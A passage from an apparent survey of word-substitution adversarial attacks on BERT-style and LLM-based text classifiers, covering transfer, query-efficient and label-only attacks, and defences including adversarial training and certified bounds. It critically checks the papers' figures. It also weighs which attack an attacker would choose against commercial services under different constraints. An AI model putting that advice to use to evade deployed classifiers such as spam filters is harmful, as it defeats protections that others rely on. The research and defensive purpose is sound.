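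Adversarial texts transferred less well to BERT than from it. With PWWS on AG News, texts made against LSTMs and convolutional networks fooled the BERT family only 17% to 19% of the time. Texts made against one member of the family fooled the family 40% of the time and the older networks about 35% of the time. An attacker who suspects that the target is a transformer therefore roughly doubles the chance of success by using a related one as the surrogate. Yuan and colleagues suggest that BERT is harder to fool because its attention is spread over more words, so changing a few has less effect. But BERT also differs from the older networks in tokenisation and pre-training, and the comparison doesn't separate these causes.

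All 63 models were trained on the same standard training sets, so the experiment doesn't measure how much transfer would drop if an attacker trained a surrogate on different reviews or news items. Someone attacking a commercial service usually has to do this.

### Several surrogates and replacement rules

A text that fools several models at once is more likely to fool another. Yuan and colleagues attacked the average of the logits from a group of surrogate models. They used a genetic algorithm to search for a group that included, for every model in the pool, at least one member whose adversarial texts often fooled that model. These groups usually beat those that a senior researcher picked by hand, and adding members beyond six helped less.

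Yuan and colleagues also used the group of models to produce a list of replacement rules. For each label and each pair of synonyms, they swapped one word for the other throughout the training texts and averaged the effect on the group's logits. To attack a new text, they applied the most damaging rules first until they had changed 30% of the words. This requires no queries to the target model, but it changes about 13 words in a 43-word news item.

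| Attack on BERT | Success, AG News | Success, MR | Queries, AG News / MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from six surrogates | 33.0% | 58.3% | 0 / 0 |
| Rules from word counts alone | 19.7% | 45.1% | 0 / 0 |
| PWWS | 33.2% | 78.5% | 178 / 98 |
| Genetic search | 65.5% | 92.8% | 498 / 167 |

The attack in the second row uses no model. It compares how strongly a word and its synonym are associated with each label in the training data. In the MR training set, for example, "brilliant" is associated more with positive reviews and "brainy" with negative ones, so the attack replaces "brilliant" with "brainy". This method fooled BERT on 45% of MR sentences. Transfer therefore seems to come partly from the training data, because models trained on the same texts learn the same accidental associations.

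On SNLI, the rules did about as well as TextFooler against three models that were not used to find them. Against one of these, the transformer XLNet, the rules succeeded on 68.4% of pairs and TextFooler on 67.7%, using 24 queries.

Like rules, phrases can transfer from one model to another. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes short phrases that an attacker can add to any text. Phrases made with an LSTM lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews by 14% to 51%. The phrases lengthen the text and do not depend on its content, so adding them is a different kind of attack from replacing words.

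### Ten attempts instead of one

*SEP-Attack* (2026) produces many candidates from four surrogates and submits the best ten. It weights the surrogates in several ways, so that each weighting leads to different texts. For each weighting, the attack replaces more words than its limit allows, then restores the original words where the replacements matter least. This guards against a poor importance ranking, because the attack can undo replacements that turn out to be useless. It favours candidates that still fool the surrogates after a few more synonym swaps, on the theory that these candidates don't depend on one model's quirks.

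The table shows success rates against BERT. "Reused TextFooler" runs TextFooler on the combined surrogates.

| Attack | Queries allowed | MR | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler on the target | 100 | 47.1% | 18.8% | 14.8% | 7.1% |
| Reused TextFooler | 10 | 19.1% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 37.4% |
| Replacement rules | 10 | 38.0% | 22.4% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| SEP-Attack | 10 | 70.2% | 58.8% | 93.0% | 99.1% |

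The limit of 100 queries severely weakens TextFooler on long texts, because the attack uses them all before it has finished ranking the words of an average IMDB review. With no such limit, its success rate in the original paper was 85%. The first row is evidence that TextFooler performs badly with few queries, but not that transfer is the stronger method when queries are plentiful.

The comparison with the other two transfer methods is fairer, and SEP-Attack easily beats both. The most likely source of its advantage is the replace-and-restore search, perhaps along with looser limits on the synonyms, because the chosen weights and the final selection seem to add little. On AG News, replacing the weights with random ones lowered the success rate only from 58.8% to 57.3%, and dropping the final selection lowered it to 58.4%. For Yelp, the same test lists 92.7% without the selection and 99.1%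 with it, but the 99.1% is probably a copying mistake, since the main results give 93.0% for Yelp and 99.1% for IMDB. The main results don't include similarity scores, so it's hard to tell how much meaning the altered texts kept.

SEP-Attack also fooled Google Cloud's sentiment service on 75.3% of a sample of 100 Yelp reviews and Alibaba Cloud's on 64.1%, compared with 16.5% and 18.6% for reused TextFooler examples. Against three large language models used as classifiers (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5), SEP-Attack succeeded on 64% to 73% of Yelp reviews and 32% to 42% of AG News items. The surrogates were much smaller and older in design than these targets, so transfer doesn't require the surrogate and target to be closely matched.

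### Drawing new texts from GBDA's distribution

Guo and colleagues made many more repeated attempts. They ran GBDA on a GPT-2 classifier, drew up to 1,000 texts from the resulting distribution, and submitted them to BERT one at a time until BERT misclassified one. The attacker needs only the label from BERT, to know when to stop. The table compares their results with the figures they report for three score-based attacks.

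| Dataset | Attack | BERT's accuracy after | Queries | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | GBDA from GPT-2 | 8.8% | 107 | 0.69 |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 213 | 0.63 |
| AG News | BAE | 13.0% | 419 | 0.75 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 12.6% | 357 | 0.57 |
| Yelp | GBDA from GPT-2 | 2.6% | 43 | 0.83 |
| Yelp | BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 273 | 0.77 |
| Yelp | BAE | 12.0% | 434 | 0.90 |
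| Yelp | TextFooler | 6.6% | 743 | 0.74 |
| IMDB | GBDA from GPT-2 | 8.5% | 116 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 454 | 0.86 |
| IMDB | BAE | 24.0% | 592 | 0.95 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 13.6% | 1,134 | 0.86 |

GBDA leaves the target model with the lowest accuracy and uses the fewest queries on all three datasets, although BAE's texts are more similar to the originals. The same GPT-2 distributions also reduced ALBERT's accuracy to 7.5% on AG News, 5.9% on Yelp and 13.1% on IMDB. RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 10.7% on AG News and 17.4% on IMDB, and XLNet's fell to 12.1% on IMDB. These attacks took between 76 and 205 queries on average.

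Transferred texts were less similar to the originals. On AG News, the texts GBDA produced by attacking BERT directly had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.69 for those transferred from GPT-2. Guo and colleagues found that a lower penalty on lost similarity made the texts transfer better and reduced the number of queries, but led to larger changes.

### The copied baselines

Guo and colleagues write that they ran all the baseline attacks on BERT classifiers from the TextAttack library. But 41 of their 42 figures for BERT-Attack and TextFooler, including the MNLI results, are identical to those that Li, Ma and colleagues had published a year earlier for different classifiers. The exception is TextFooler's accuracy on AG News, which Guo and colleagues report as 12.6% instead of 12.5%.

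New runs would not have given the same numbers. With 1,000 texts and an accuracy near 10%, a fresh sample alone typically moves the result by about a percentage point, and the average number of queries would change too. The classifiers weren't the same either:

| BERT's accuracy before the attack | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the BERT-Attack paper | 94.2% | 95.6% | 90.9% |
| In the GBDA paper | 95.1% | 97.3% | 93.0% |

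Query counts on Yelp show that the GBDA comparison took its TextFooler numbers from the BERT-Attack paper by Li, Ma and colleagues. Both give 743 queries, while Jin and colleagues give 827 in their published TextFooler paper. Guo and colleagues also write that GBDA, their white-box attack, lowers "the same model's accuracy from 94.2 to 2.5", but 94.2% is the starting accuracy in the BERT-Attack paper, and their own classifier started at 95.1%. The BAE rows in the comparison may be new runs, since BAE's own paper used other, shorter texts.

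GBDA's success rates, which allow for the different starting accuracies, are higher than BERT-Attack's by 2.0 points on AG News, 2.7 on Yelp and 3.4 on IMDB. Differences in classifiers, test texts and filters can easily produce gaps of that size. BERT-Attack's own success rate on AG News differs by 25 points between two papers. The table therefore shows that GBDA's transfer attack is roughly as effective as the score-based ones, but not which is more effective.

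The similarity scores are no easier to compare, because BERT-Attack's average leaves out its least similar texts and GBDA's does not.

### What the query count leaves out

The query column counts only texts submitted to BERT. Before submitting any, GBDA runs 1,000 sampled mixtures through the GPT-2 classifier. The target's owner doesn't see these runs, so it is right to exclude them when the concern is detection or the price of an online service. But they still take computing time and require a surrogate that can already perform the classification task.

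Guo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the same task as the target. They call their setting "strictly more restrictive" than that of earlier attacks because it needs only the target's labels. TextFooler needs scores, but its attacker can start without labelled reviews or a classifier of their own, so Guo and colleagues' setting is less restrictive in that respect.

### One text or a thousand

A single reused text and a long series of draws answer different questions. The first measures how often an average adversarial text transfers. The second measures how often at least one of many does. If each draw independently has probability p of fooling the target, the chance of success within n draws is

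1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that a single draw succeeds, is 1%, at least one of 1,000 draws will almost always succeed. If p is 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 draws is still 63%. In TextFooler's test, IMDB reviews transferred between models about 15% of the time. At that rate, ten draws would produce at least one success 80% of the time if the draws were independent.

GBDA's average query counts give a rough idea of p. On AG News, the attack averaged 107 queries per text, and BERT still classified 8.8% of the texts correctly after 1,000 draws. If the average includes failed attacks, which is consistent with the figures for every transfer test in the paper, those failures would account for 88 of the 107 queries. The remaining 19 would come from the other texts, which works out to about 21 queries for each of them. If each of these texts had the same chance of success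 per draw, that chance would be about one in 21, and a single draw would fool BERT less than 5% of the time. The true rate is probably higher because some texts are easier than others, but these figures give no reason to think that GBDA's individual draws transfer unusually well.

The attack looks more practical than its limit of 1,000 draws suggests. Successful attacks averaged about 21 draws, so at least three-quarters of them must have finished within 100.

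More attempts also raise the risk of a false success, because a few draws in a thousand may change the meaning enough to change the correct label. An attacker who stops at the first flipped label will tend to pick those draws, and Guo and colleagues apply no final filter to them. Reusing one text makes such false successes less likely.

### What each approach needs

| Approach | Output needed from the target | Surrogate and task data | Queries per text |
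|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE | Scores | Neither | Tens to thousands |
| One reused text, or replacement rules | None | Usually both | 1, to deliver the text |
| SEP-Attack | Labels | Both, with several surrogates | Up to 10 |
| GBDA from a surrogate | Labels | Both, with access to the surrogate's gradients | Up to 1,000 |

An attacker with no labelled data can try to copy the target by submitting many texts and training a surrogate model on the outputs. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021) studies this method against online services built on BERT. The attacker has to query the target at the start, but can then use the copy for any number of texts. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* notes that attackers can also train a surrogate on outside data.

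If the target returns scores and allows hundreds of queries, a score-based search is the safer choice because it adapts to the target and doesn't require guessing how the owner trained it. If the target returns only labels and the attacker has similar training data, repeatedly generating adversarial texts against a surrogate and trying them on the target makes better use of the queries, especially for long texts. Without such data, the attacker can use a label-only attack that needs no surrogate. A spammer who gets one chance to pass a filter can't run any of these searches on the target. The best option is then a text that fools several surrogates, including one related to the target, but it will often fail.

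## Fewer queries and less output, 2021 to 2026

The owner of an online classifier can charge for each query, limit how many an account may send, or look for suspicious patterns. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) point out in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* that a single account that sends many queries often attracts suspicion. Queries also take computing time, which matters to researchers with modest hardware. From 2021 on, several groups therefore tried to cut the number of queries without lowering the success rates, while others worked on attacks that don't use scores.

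TextFooler uses queries to rank the words and to try substitutes. It averaged 1,134 queries per IMDB review against BERT, of which about 215 went to ranking, one per word, and the other 900 or so to substitutes. On AG News, ranking accounts for about 43 of 357 queries. A ranking that needed no queries would therefore save TextFooler only 12% to 19% of its queries on these datasets, unless it also put the words in a better order. It would save PWWS more, because PWWS already tests every synonym during ranking.

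### Ranking with attention and hashing

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, rank words without deleting any. The attacker trains a separate network on similar texts, such as Yelp reviews for an attack on an IMDB classifier. In one pass, the network's attention mechanism weights every word in a review by its contribution to the prediction, without querying the target model.

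The attack also estimates how much damage a synonym could do at each position. It puts every synonym of a word into the text, discards versions that break the constraints, and turns the rest into vectors with USE. It then groups similar versions by locality-sensitive hashing, a method that tends to give nearby vectors the same code. Each digit of the code comes from a random vector r and the text's vector u:

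h(u) = 1 if r · u ≥ 0, otherwise 0

Two texts whose vectors are an angle θ apart get the same digit with probability 1 − θ/π. The attack's codes have five digits, so two texts 10 degrees apart get the same code with probability (1 − 10/180)⁵, or about 75%. The attack repeats the hashing 15 times and keeps the round with the fewest groups.

The attack then submits one random text from each group. If 20 synonyms of "dreadful" fall into three groups, this takes three queries instead of 20. The word's final score is its attention weight times the largest drop in the correct label's probability. The attack then replaces words in ranked order, testing the permitted synonyms one by one.

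Maheshwary and colleagues compared the method with four earlier searches, each in its own search space. These are the results for BERT on IMDB.

| Earlier search | Queries, earlier / new | Success rate, earlier / new |
|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 81,351 / 737 | 99.0% / 97.4% |
| Genetic | 7,945 / 379 | 66.3% / 71.1% |
| PWWS | 1,584 / 563 | 97.5% / 96.4% |
| TextFooler | 1,130 / 750 | 98.8% / 98.4% |

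They report an average saving of 75%, but this average includes savings over the swarm and genetic searches, which Yoo and colleagues had already shown to use very large numbers of queries. The saving over TextFooler was 34% on IMDB and 12% on MNLI. The IMDB saving was 380 queries, more than TextFooler uses to rank all the words in an average review, so part of it must have come from trying fewer substitutes.

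They also removed parts of the ranking, using the PWWS search space.

| Ranking on IMDB | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 90.5% | 13.3% | 508 |
| Attention only | 94.0% | 9.3% | 851 |
| Hashing only | 95.3% | 8.0% | 695 |
| Both | 96.4% | 7.5% | 563 |

Random order used the fewest queries and still succeeded on nine in ten reviews, but it changed almost twice as many words as the full method. The attention-only version used 343 more queries than random order, which is odd because it changed fewer words and neither version should need queries for ranking. Perhaps the attention-only version still tested synonyms while ranking, in which case the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of hashing.

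### Halving the text

*BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2024) adapted binary search to find an influential word. BinarySelect submits the text without its first half, then without its second half. It repeats this on the half whose removal lowers the correct label's probability more, until one word is left.

In a 200-word text, the segments shrink to 100, 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1 words. That makes eight rounds of two queries, or 16 in all, in line with the formula 2 log₂ 200 ≈ 15.3. Deleting each word separately takes 200 queries. To find the next word, BinarySelect reuses the scores it already has and returns to the most damaging segment not yet fully explored. Exploring every segment takes 398 queries, almost twice as many as single-word deletion, so the method saves queries only when a few changes are enough.

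On IMDB, Ghosh and Rusert found that BinarySelect needed an average of 17 queries to find the first word and 57 to find the first ten, compared with 231 for single-word deletion. On AG News, finding ten words took 36 queries instead of 40. But the two methods often find different words. In 583 of 1,000 IMDB reviews, the word that deletion ranked highest was not among BinarySelect's first ten. One likely reason is that a half of the text with several fairly important words can outweigh the half with the most important word.

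They then attacked BERT by replacing up to 15 words with WordNet synonyms. The success rates below are calculated from their accuracies before and after the attack.

| Dataset | Success rate, deletion / BinarySelect | Queries, deletion / BinarySelect |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 52.6% / 47.1% | 222 / 150 |
| IMDB | 44.4% / 28.5% | 317 / 173 |
| AG News | 37.1% / 35.3% | 125 / 127 |

On Yelp, BinarySelect used a third fewer queries, but the number of successful attacks fell by a tenth. On IMDB, it used 45% fewer queries, but successful attacks fell by more than a third. It did not reduce queries on AG News. With no limit on the number of changed words, it used 526 queries against DistilBERT on IMDB, compared with 407 for deletion.

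Ghosh and Rusert calculated that an attacker who knew how many changes each text needed could cut the average from 407 queries to 341 by using BinarySelect only for texts that need up to 30 changes and deletion for the rest. When they used the classifier's initial confidence to guess which texts those were, the average was at least 419, which is worse than using deletion every time.

*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) combines the two methods within a single text. Hybrid Select repeatedly splits the text into N segments, then switches to deleting single words once a segment is shorter than 10% of the text. With N = 3, the segments of a 200-word text shrink to about 67, 23 and then 8 words. The splits take nine queries and the deletions take eight, for a total of 17, one more than BinarySelect's 16. But the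 attack now has separate scores for eight words instead of two, which should reduce the queries needed to find the next words.

Another version first splits the text into sentences to avoid cutting through phrases. Dynamic Select chooses N based on the text's length, using the value that needed the fewest queries on separate validation texts.

Against DistilBERT on IMDB, the sentence version with N = 3 used 362 queries per successful attack, 15% fewer than the 425 used by single-word deletion, the method most attacks use. Its success rate was 98%, compared with 99% for deletion. Belde and colleagues report savings of up to 25.82%, but their example uses BinarySelect's 484 queries as the baseline. Compared with deletion, the best versions saved 10% on AG News, 3% on Yelp and about a quarter on MR, where the query counts were small (37, down from 50). Against GPT-2 on Yelp, none of the versions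 beat deletion.

### Choosing substitutes in advance

TextFooler uses most of its queries to test substitutes, so choosing them better could save more queries than ranking the words faster. Lee and colleagues applied Bayesian optimisation to this problem in 2022. The technique fits a statistical model to the scores of the texts submitted so far and uses its predictions to choose the next text, so the attacker doesn't have to test every option.

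Enhos and colleagues instead learn good substitutions before the attack begins. They take the 200 most frequent words in the IMDB data, leaving out stop words and names, and run a modified TextFooler on reviews that contain them. They record which replacements flip the label, then score each replacement of a word w by w′:

score = C + L + F − S ± ε

C is the fall in the classifier's confidence in the correct label. L comes from an adapted version of LIME, which explains a classifier's decision by fitting a linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. F is the number of times this replacement flipped a label, divided by the number of times the attack replaced w with any word. S penalises a loss of similarity, and ε rewards or penalises the replacement according to its record in earlier attacks.

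The attack keeps one dictionary for positive reviews and another for negative ones, because a swap that works in one direction, such as "brilliant" to "brainy", rarely works in reverse. On a new review, it applies the highest-scoring replacements until the label flips or it has tried 30. It then undoes each unnecessary change.

The table shows results against BERT on IMDB. E2A is an earlier attack that uses a separate set of texts to learn which words matter but doesn't score the replacements.

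| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 97.4% | 7.4% | 1,439 |
| TextFooler | 99.0% | 14.1% | 107 |
| E2A | 99.4% | 4.1% | 39 |
| Dictionary built on the target | 99.7% | 5.4% | 27 |
| Dictionary built on a similar model | 99.3% | 5.0% | 30 |

The 27 queries don't include those used to build the dictionary. The paper gives conflicting figures for the number of preparatory attacks, the lowest being about 100,000. The dictionary saves 79 queries per review compared with TextFooler, so even if each preparatory attack took only one query, an attacker would need to attack more than 1,200 reviews to save as many queries as the preparation used. Building the dictionary on a similar model avoids most of this problem, because the target's owner never sees those queries. The scores in both dictionaries in the table had also been adjusted over 2,000 earlier attacks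 on the target. Without that adjustment, the dictionary from the similar model still succeeded on 97.7% of reviews, using 31 queries per review.

The 107 queries reported for TextFooler are hard to reconcile with its own paper, because ranking the words in an average IMDB review would take more than that. The test must have used much shorter reviews or a different version of the attack, so its query counts are weak evidence of how many queries the dictionary would save on full-length reviews.

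Five English teachers read 100 of the altered texts and gave them their original label 95.6% of the time on average. They rated the similarity to the originals at 3.6 out of 5 and described the writing as "clunky" and "unnatural".

### Changing a single word

An attacker who knows that a word often flips the label can try that word first. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, found that many attacks succeed with a single-word change and that the same words recur across attacks. For instance, inserting "online" repeatedly made BERT label business news as technology news.

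They measure each word's power by its flip capability κ(w). This is the share of correctly classified texts in which putting w in place of some existing word changes the prediction. The classifier's robustness ρ is then

ρ = 1 − average of κ(w) over the whole vocabulary

If a vocabulary had three words, with κ values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, ρ would be 0.8. Xu and colleagues computed ρ for BERT by trying every word at every position, which took 197 hours on a GPU for AG News and 115 for MR. ρ was 0.909 for AG News and 0.838 for MR, so an average word could flip about 9% of the news items and 16% of the film reviews. The most powerful 0.1% of words could flip up to 39% and 49%, respectively.

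These measures don't account for meaning, so replacing "brilliant" with "terrible" counts as a flip even though the prediction should change. A low ρ therefore shows that replacing single words changes the classifier's predictions, but not how often the new predictions are wrong.

SP-Attack takes the 50 words with the highest estimated κ and tries them at random positions. It stops when it has found 50 versions that flip the label or has run out of candidates. It then picks the version with the highest value of

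3 × USE similarity − 20 × (new perplexity / original perplexity)

With these weights, the choice depends mostly on fluency. A rise in perplexity of 15% of the original value counts as much as a fall in similarity from 1 to 0. The attack may also need many queries. Collecting 50 successful versions takes at least 50 queries, and a 43-word news item has 2,150 candidates.

The table below compares attacks on BERT, counting an attack as successful only if the USE similarity is above 0.8. The column for one-word successes gives each attack's success rate multiplied by the share of its successes that changed one word.

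| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Success with one changed word | Original label kept, according to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 65.2% | 11.1% | 80% |
| AG News | BAE | 19.3% | 6.9% | not given |
| AG News | CLARE | 84.4% | 32.6% | 82% |
| AG News | SP-Attack | 82.7% | 82.7% | 87% |
| MR | TextFooler | 72.4% | 35.6% | 69% |
| MR | BAE | 41.3% | 27.5% | not given |
| MR | CLARE | 90.0% | 59.6% | 83% |
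| MR | SP-Attack | 93.5% | 93.5% | 93% |

SP-Attack does about as well with a single change as CLARE does with several, and readers more often thought that its texts kept their label. Readers rated the three attacks they compared almost equally on similarity.

SP-Attack uses the classifier's gradients to estimate κ, while its three rivals use only the classifier's scores. *SoK* (2023), which examines pitfalls in testing black-box attacks, argues that researchers should compare attacks that have the same knowledge of the target. In an experiment with image classifiers, adding a simple transfer step to an older attack let it beat a newer method that already had access to surrogate models. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could compute the list of powerful words and leak it, which is plausible but is a different threat from an outsider who sees only scores. They also propose SP-Defense,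 which trains the classifier on one-word changes.

### Attacks that see only the label

Without scores, an attacker can't rank words by how much changing each one lowers the classifier's confidence. Many hard-label attacks therefore replace words with synonyms until the label is wrong, then restore as many of the original words as they can while keeping it wrong.

In an invented example, an attack replaces four words in the negative review "A tedious film with dreadful acting" to get "A slow movie with awful performances", which the classifier labels positive.

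| Text submitted | Label | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A slow **film** with awful performances | Positive | Keep "film" |
| A **tedious** film with awful performances | Negative | Go back to "slow" |
| A slow film with **dreadful** performances | Negative | Go back to "awful" |
| A slow film with awful **acting** | Positive | Keep "acting" |

The attack ends with "A slow film with awful acting", which has two changed words instead of four. The attacker learned from each query only whether a restoration was safe. With scores, the attacker could also have seen which restoration lowered confidence the least and made that one first. The order matters because restoring "film" may use up margin the attack needs to restore "tedious".

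Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) write in *OASIS* that SSPAttack follows this procedure. HQA-Attack also starts from a misclassified text, but then refines the substitutes and the positions it changes. LeapAttack looks for a direction across the classifier's decision boundary. It estimates something like a gradient from small changes and uses it to choose positions and synonyms together. LimeAttack uses a local explanation method to rank words approximately, then runs a beam search.

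*OASIS* combines existing attacks. Chen and colleagues observed that label-only attacks succeed on partly different texts, so a second attack can succeed on some texts where the first fails. They looked for the best sequence of three attacks from a set of seven, using 100 film reviews and a BERT classifier, and judged each sequence by its success rate and the share of words it changed. The best sequence was HQA-Attack, VIWHard, then TextHacker. VIWHard uses a surrogate model to pick important words, and TextHacker learns from earlier label flips. Each attack starts again from the original text with the remaining queries.

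Chen and colleagues used a genetic algorithm because they considered it impractical to test every sequence, but there are only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 sequences. A genetic search with 30 candidates over ten generations can make about 300 evaluations. Testing all 210 sequences would have been simpler and would have guaranteed the best result on those 100 reviews.

They then reused the winning sequence on other datasets and models. Every attack could use up to 1,000 queries per text and change at most 10% of the words, and it had to keep the similarity at 0.9 or higher. The table gives success rates against DistilBERT, with the share of words changed in brackets. The Yahoo dataset has ten labels and texts that average 151 words.

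| Dataset | LimeAttack | LeapAttack | SSPAttack | HQA-Attack | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 31.6% (6.8%) | 18.7% (6.9%) | 36.0% (7.0%) | 43.8% (7.0%) | 44.8% (6.9%) |
| AG News | 12.9% (4.2%) | 15.4% (5.7%) | 23.8% (5.6%) | 32.5% (6.0%) | 36.8% (6.0%) |
| Yahoo | 30.6% (2.8%) | 36.8% (4.0%) | 46.9% (3.9%) | 55.6% (4.0%) | 61.2% (3.9%) |
| Yelp | 19.0% (2.4%) | 52.0% (4.3%) | 58.2% (4.1%) | 73.9% (3.9%) | 75.1% (4.0%) |

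LimeAttack seems to make the smallest changes to the longer texts, but the averages cover only successful attacks, and an attack that succeeds only on easy texts will need few changes. Against DistilBERT, OASIS beats HQA-Attack by 1.0 to 5.6 points, so most of its success there probably comes from the first attack in the sequence. The later attacks matter more when the first suits the target poorly. Against Qwen2.5, a large language model used without fine-tuning, HQA-Attack succeeded on 18.5% of SST-2 sentences and OASIS on 48.7%.

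Another result makes the smaller gains hard to trust. Against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on Yahoo, HQA-Attack alone succeeded on 55.8% of texts, but a hand-picked sequence of attacks starting with HQA-Attack succeeded on only 49.5%. If the first attack gets the full budget, as the method's description requires, adding others after it can't turn its successes into failures. Either the test cut HQA-Attack short or the results vary by several points from run to run. OASIS scored 56.5% in the same test, less than a point above HQA-Attack.

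### How much scores are worth

These experiments don't measure how much an attacker gains from seeing scores. Chen and colleagues included a combination that ends with TextFooler, which normally needs scores. Against DistilBERT, the combination succeeded on 42.1% of SST-2 sentences but 18.4% of Yelp reviews. However, they group it with the label-only attacks, so its results can't serve as a score-based comparison.

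Comparing results across papers doesn't show how much scores help either. The dictionary attack flipped over 99% of IMDB reviews with about 30 queries, while OASIS flipped 75% of Yelp reviews with up to 1,000. This gap can't be attributed to scores alone, because OASIS had to meet much stricter limits, and TextFooler's success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points when Morris and colleagues tightened its constraints. The two kinds of attack also use queries differently. A score-based attack usually stops soon after the label flips, whereas an attack like HQA-Attack starts with a flipped label and uses its queries to make the changes smaller. Isolating the value of scores would require running both kinds of attack with the same classifier, substitutes, constraints and query limit, and comparing how many texts each can flip.

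## Training and proofs against word substitution, 2018 to 2026

A developer can adversarially train a classifier by running TextFooler on it, adding the altered texts to the training data under their original labels, and training again. Jin and colleagues found that this made BERT harder to fool, while Morris and colleagues found no significant change.

Jin and colleagues attacked the MR and SNLI training sets, added the altered texts that fooled BERT to those sets, and trained BERT from scratch on the enlarged data. They then attacked the new model.

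| | MR, before / after retraining | SNLI, before / after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the attack | 11.5% / 18.7% | 4.0% / 8.3% |
| Words changed | 16.7% / 21.0% | 18.5% / 20.1% |

In a preliminary experiment, retraining made the attack a little harder, but the attack still left the model wrong on more than four in five MR reviews.

Morris and colleagues attacked all 9,595 reviews in their MR training set. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples, and TFAdjusted, their stricter version of it, produced 825. They added each set of examples to a separate copy of the training data and fine-tuned BERT on it for ten epochs (passes through the data). They trained five models from different random starting points on each training set, including the original. In attacks using 1,000 test reviews, the models trained with adversarial examples were about as easy to fool as those trained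 without them. Adding the TextFooler examples slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews, and adding the TFAdjusted examples slightly raised it.

Robustness varied a lot between starting points and even between epochs of the same run. Morris and colleagues therefore suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained one model on each training set and happened to get a more robust one the second time. This is plausible, since variation between training runs could explain a rise of 7.2 points. The choice of the 1,000 reviews probably can't explain it, because it gives the difference between two accuracies a standard error of about 1.6 points. The negative result is better supported because it comes from repeated runs, though five noisy runs could still miss a small benefit. Alzantot and colleagues had also found no benefit from training on the output of their genetic search.

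Both groups generated their examples once, against a model that they then replaced. The new model may have weak points that the old examples don't cover. On SNLI, the attack sometimes changes the correct answer, so retraining with the old labels also trains the model on some wrong answers.

### Attacking the model while it trains

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, generate new adversarial examples during training. TextFooler is too slow for this, so they built a faster attack called A2T. It ranks words by the classifier's gradients, which developers can compute for their own model. This takes a single backward pass instead of one query per word. A2T also uses a sentence encoder that needs less computation. Yoo and Qi report that training with A2T made BERT and RoBERTa more robust to A2T and to other word-substitution attacks.

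Xu and colleagues compared A2T with SP-Defense, their own method for resisting single-word changes. SP-Defense alters training texts in three ways, always keeping the original label:

- It uses gradients to find the one replacement most likely to cause an error.
- It replaces a random word with another random word from the vocabulary.
- It inserts, in place of a random word, one that occurs much more often in texts with other labels.

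Half of the texts in every training batch get the gradient-based change. The rest are a mixture of unaltered texts and texts altered in the other two ways. The table shows how often SP-Attack, the paper's single-word attack, fooled BERT after this training.

| Training | AG News | MR | SST-2 | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.7% | 93.5% | 82.1% | 92.1% |
| Random replacements only | 66.2% | 84.2% | 77.9% | 89.2% |
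| A2T | 62.7% | 69.3% | 69.5% | 87.3% |
| SP-Defense | 33.7% | 61.8% | 68.8% | 64.4% |

SP-Defense did best on all four datasets, but only barely on SST-2. BERT's accuracy on unaltered texts changed little, rising by 0.6 points on AG News and falling by 0.2 to 1.3 points on the other datasets. The comparison favours SP-Defense because it trains against exactly the kind of change that SP-Attack makes. But the success rates of TextFooler, BAE and CLARE also fell in 20 of 24 tests. SP-Defense doesn't reliably help every model. On MR, SP-Attack fooled DistilBERT 73.2% of the time after ordinary training and 73.4% after SP-Defense.

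Much of the improvement also fails to carry over to new texts. SP-Defense raised BERT's ρ, the share of sentence-and-word pairs in which substituting the word into the sentence can't flip the label, from 86.4% to 99.8% on MR training sentences, but only from 77.2% to 83.1% on test sentences. Because neither ρ nor the three changes take meaning into account, a higher ρ partly reflects a classifier whose label stays the same even when a substituted word should change it.

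### Bounding every synonym at once

A defence that withstands one attack may fail against a better search. A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a particular text can alter its label. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which there is such a proof. The classifier's true accuracy against permitted changes lies between certified accuracy, which can be too low because the method may fail to prove that a safe text is safe, and accuracy under attack, which can be too high because the attack may miss a change that would alter the label.

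*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used interval bounds. Suppose a simple classifier adds up one score per word and outputs "negative" if the total is below zero.

| Original word | Permitted words and their scores | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| dreadful | dreadful −2.0, awful −1.6, terrible −2.3 | −2.3 to −1.6 |
| film | film 0.1, movie 0.4, picture 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

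The total for any version of "dreadful film" must lie between −2.2 and −1.2, so all nine versions are negative. Proving this takes two additions instead of nine queries. Each further word multiplies the number of versions but requires only two more additions.

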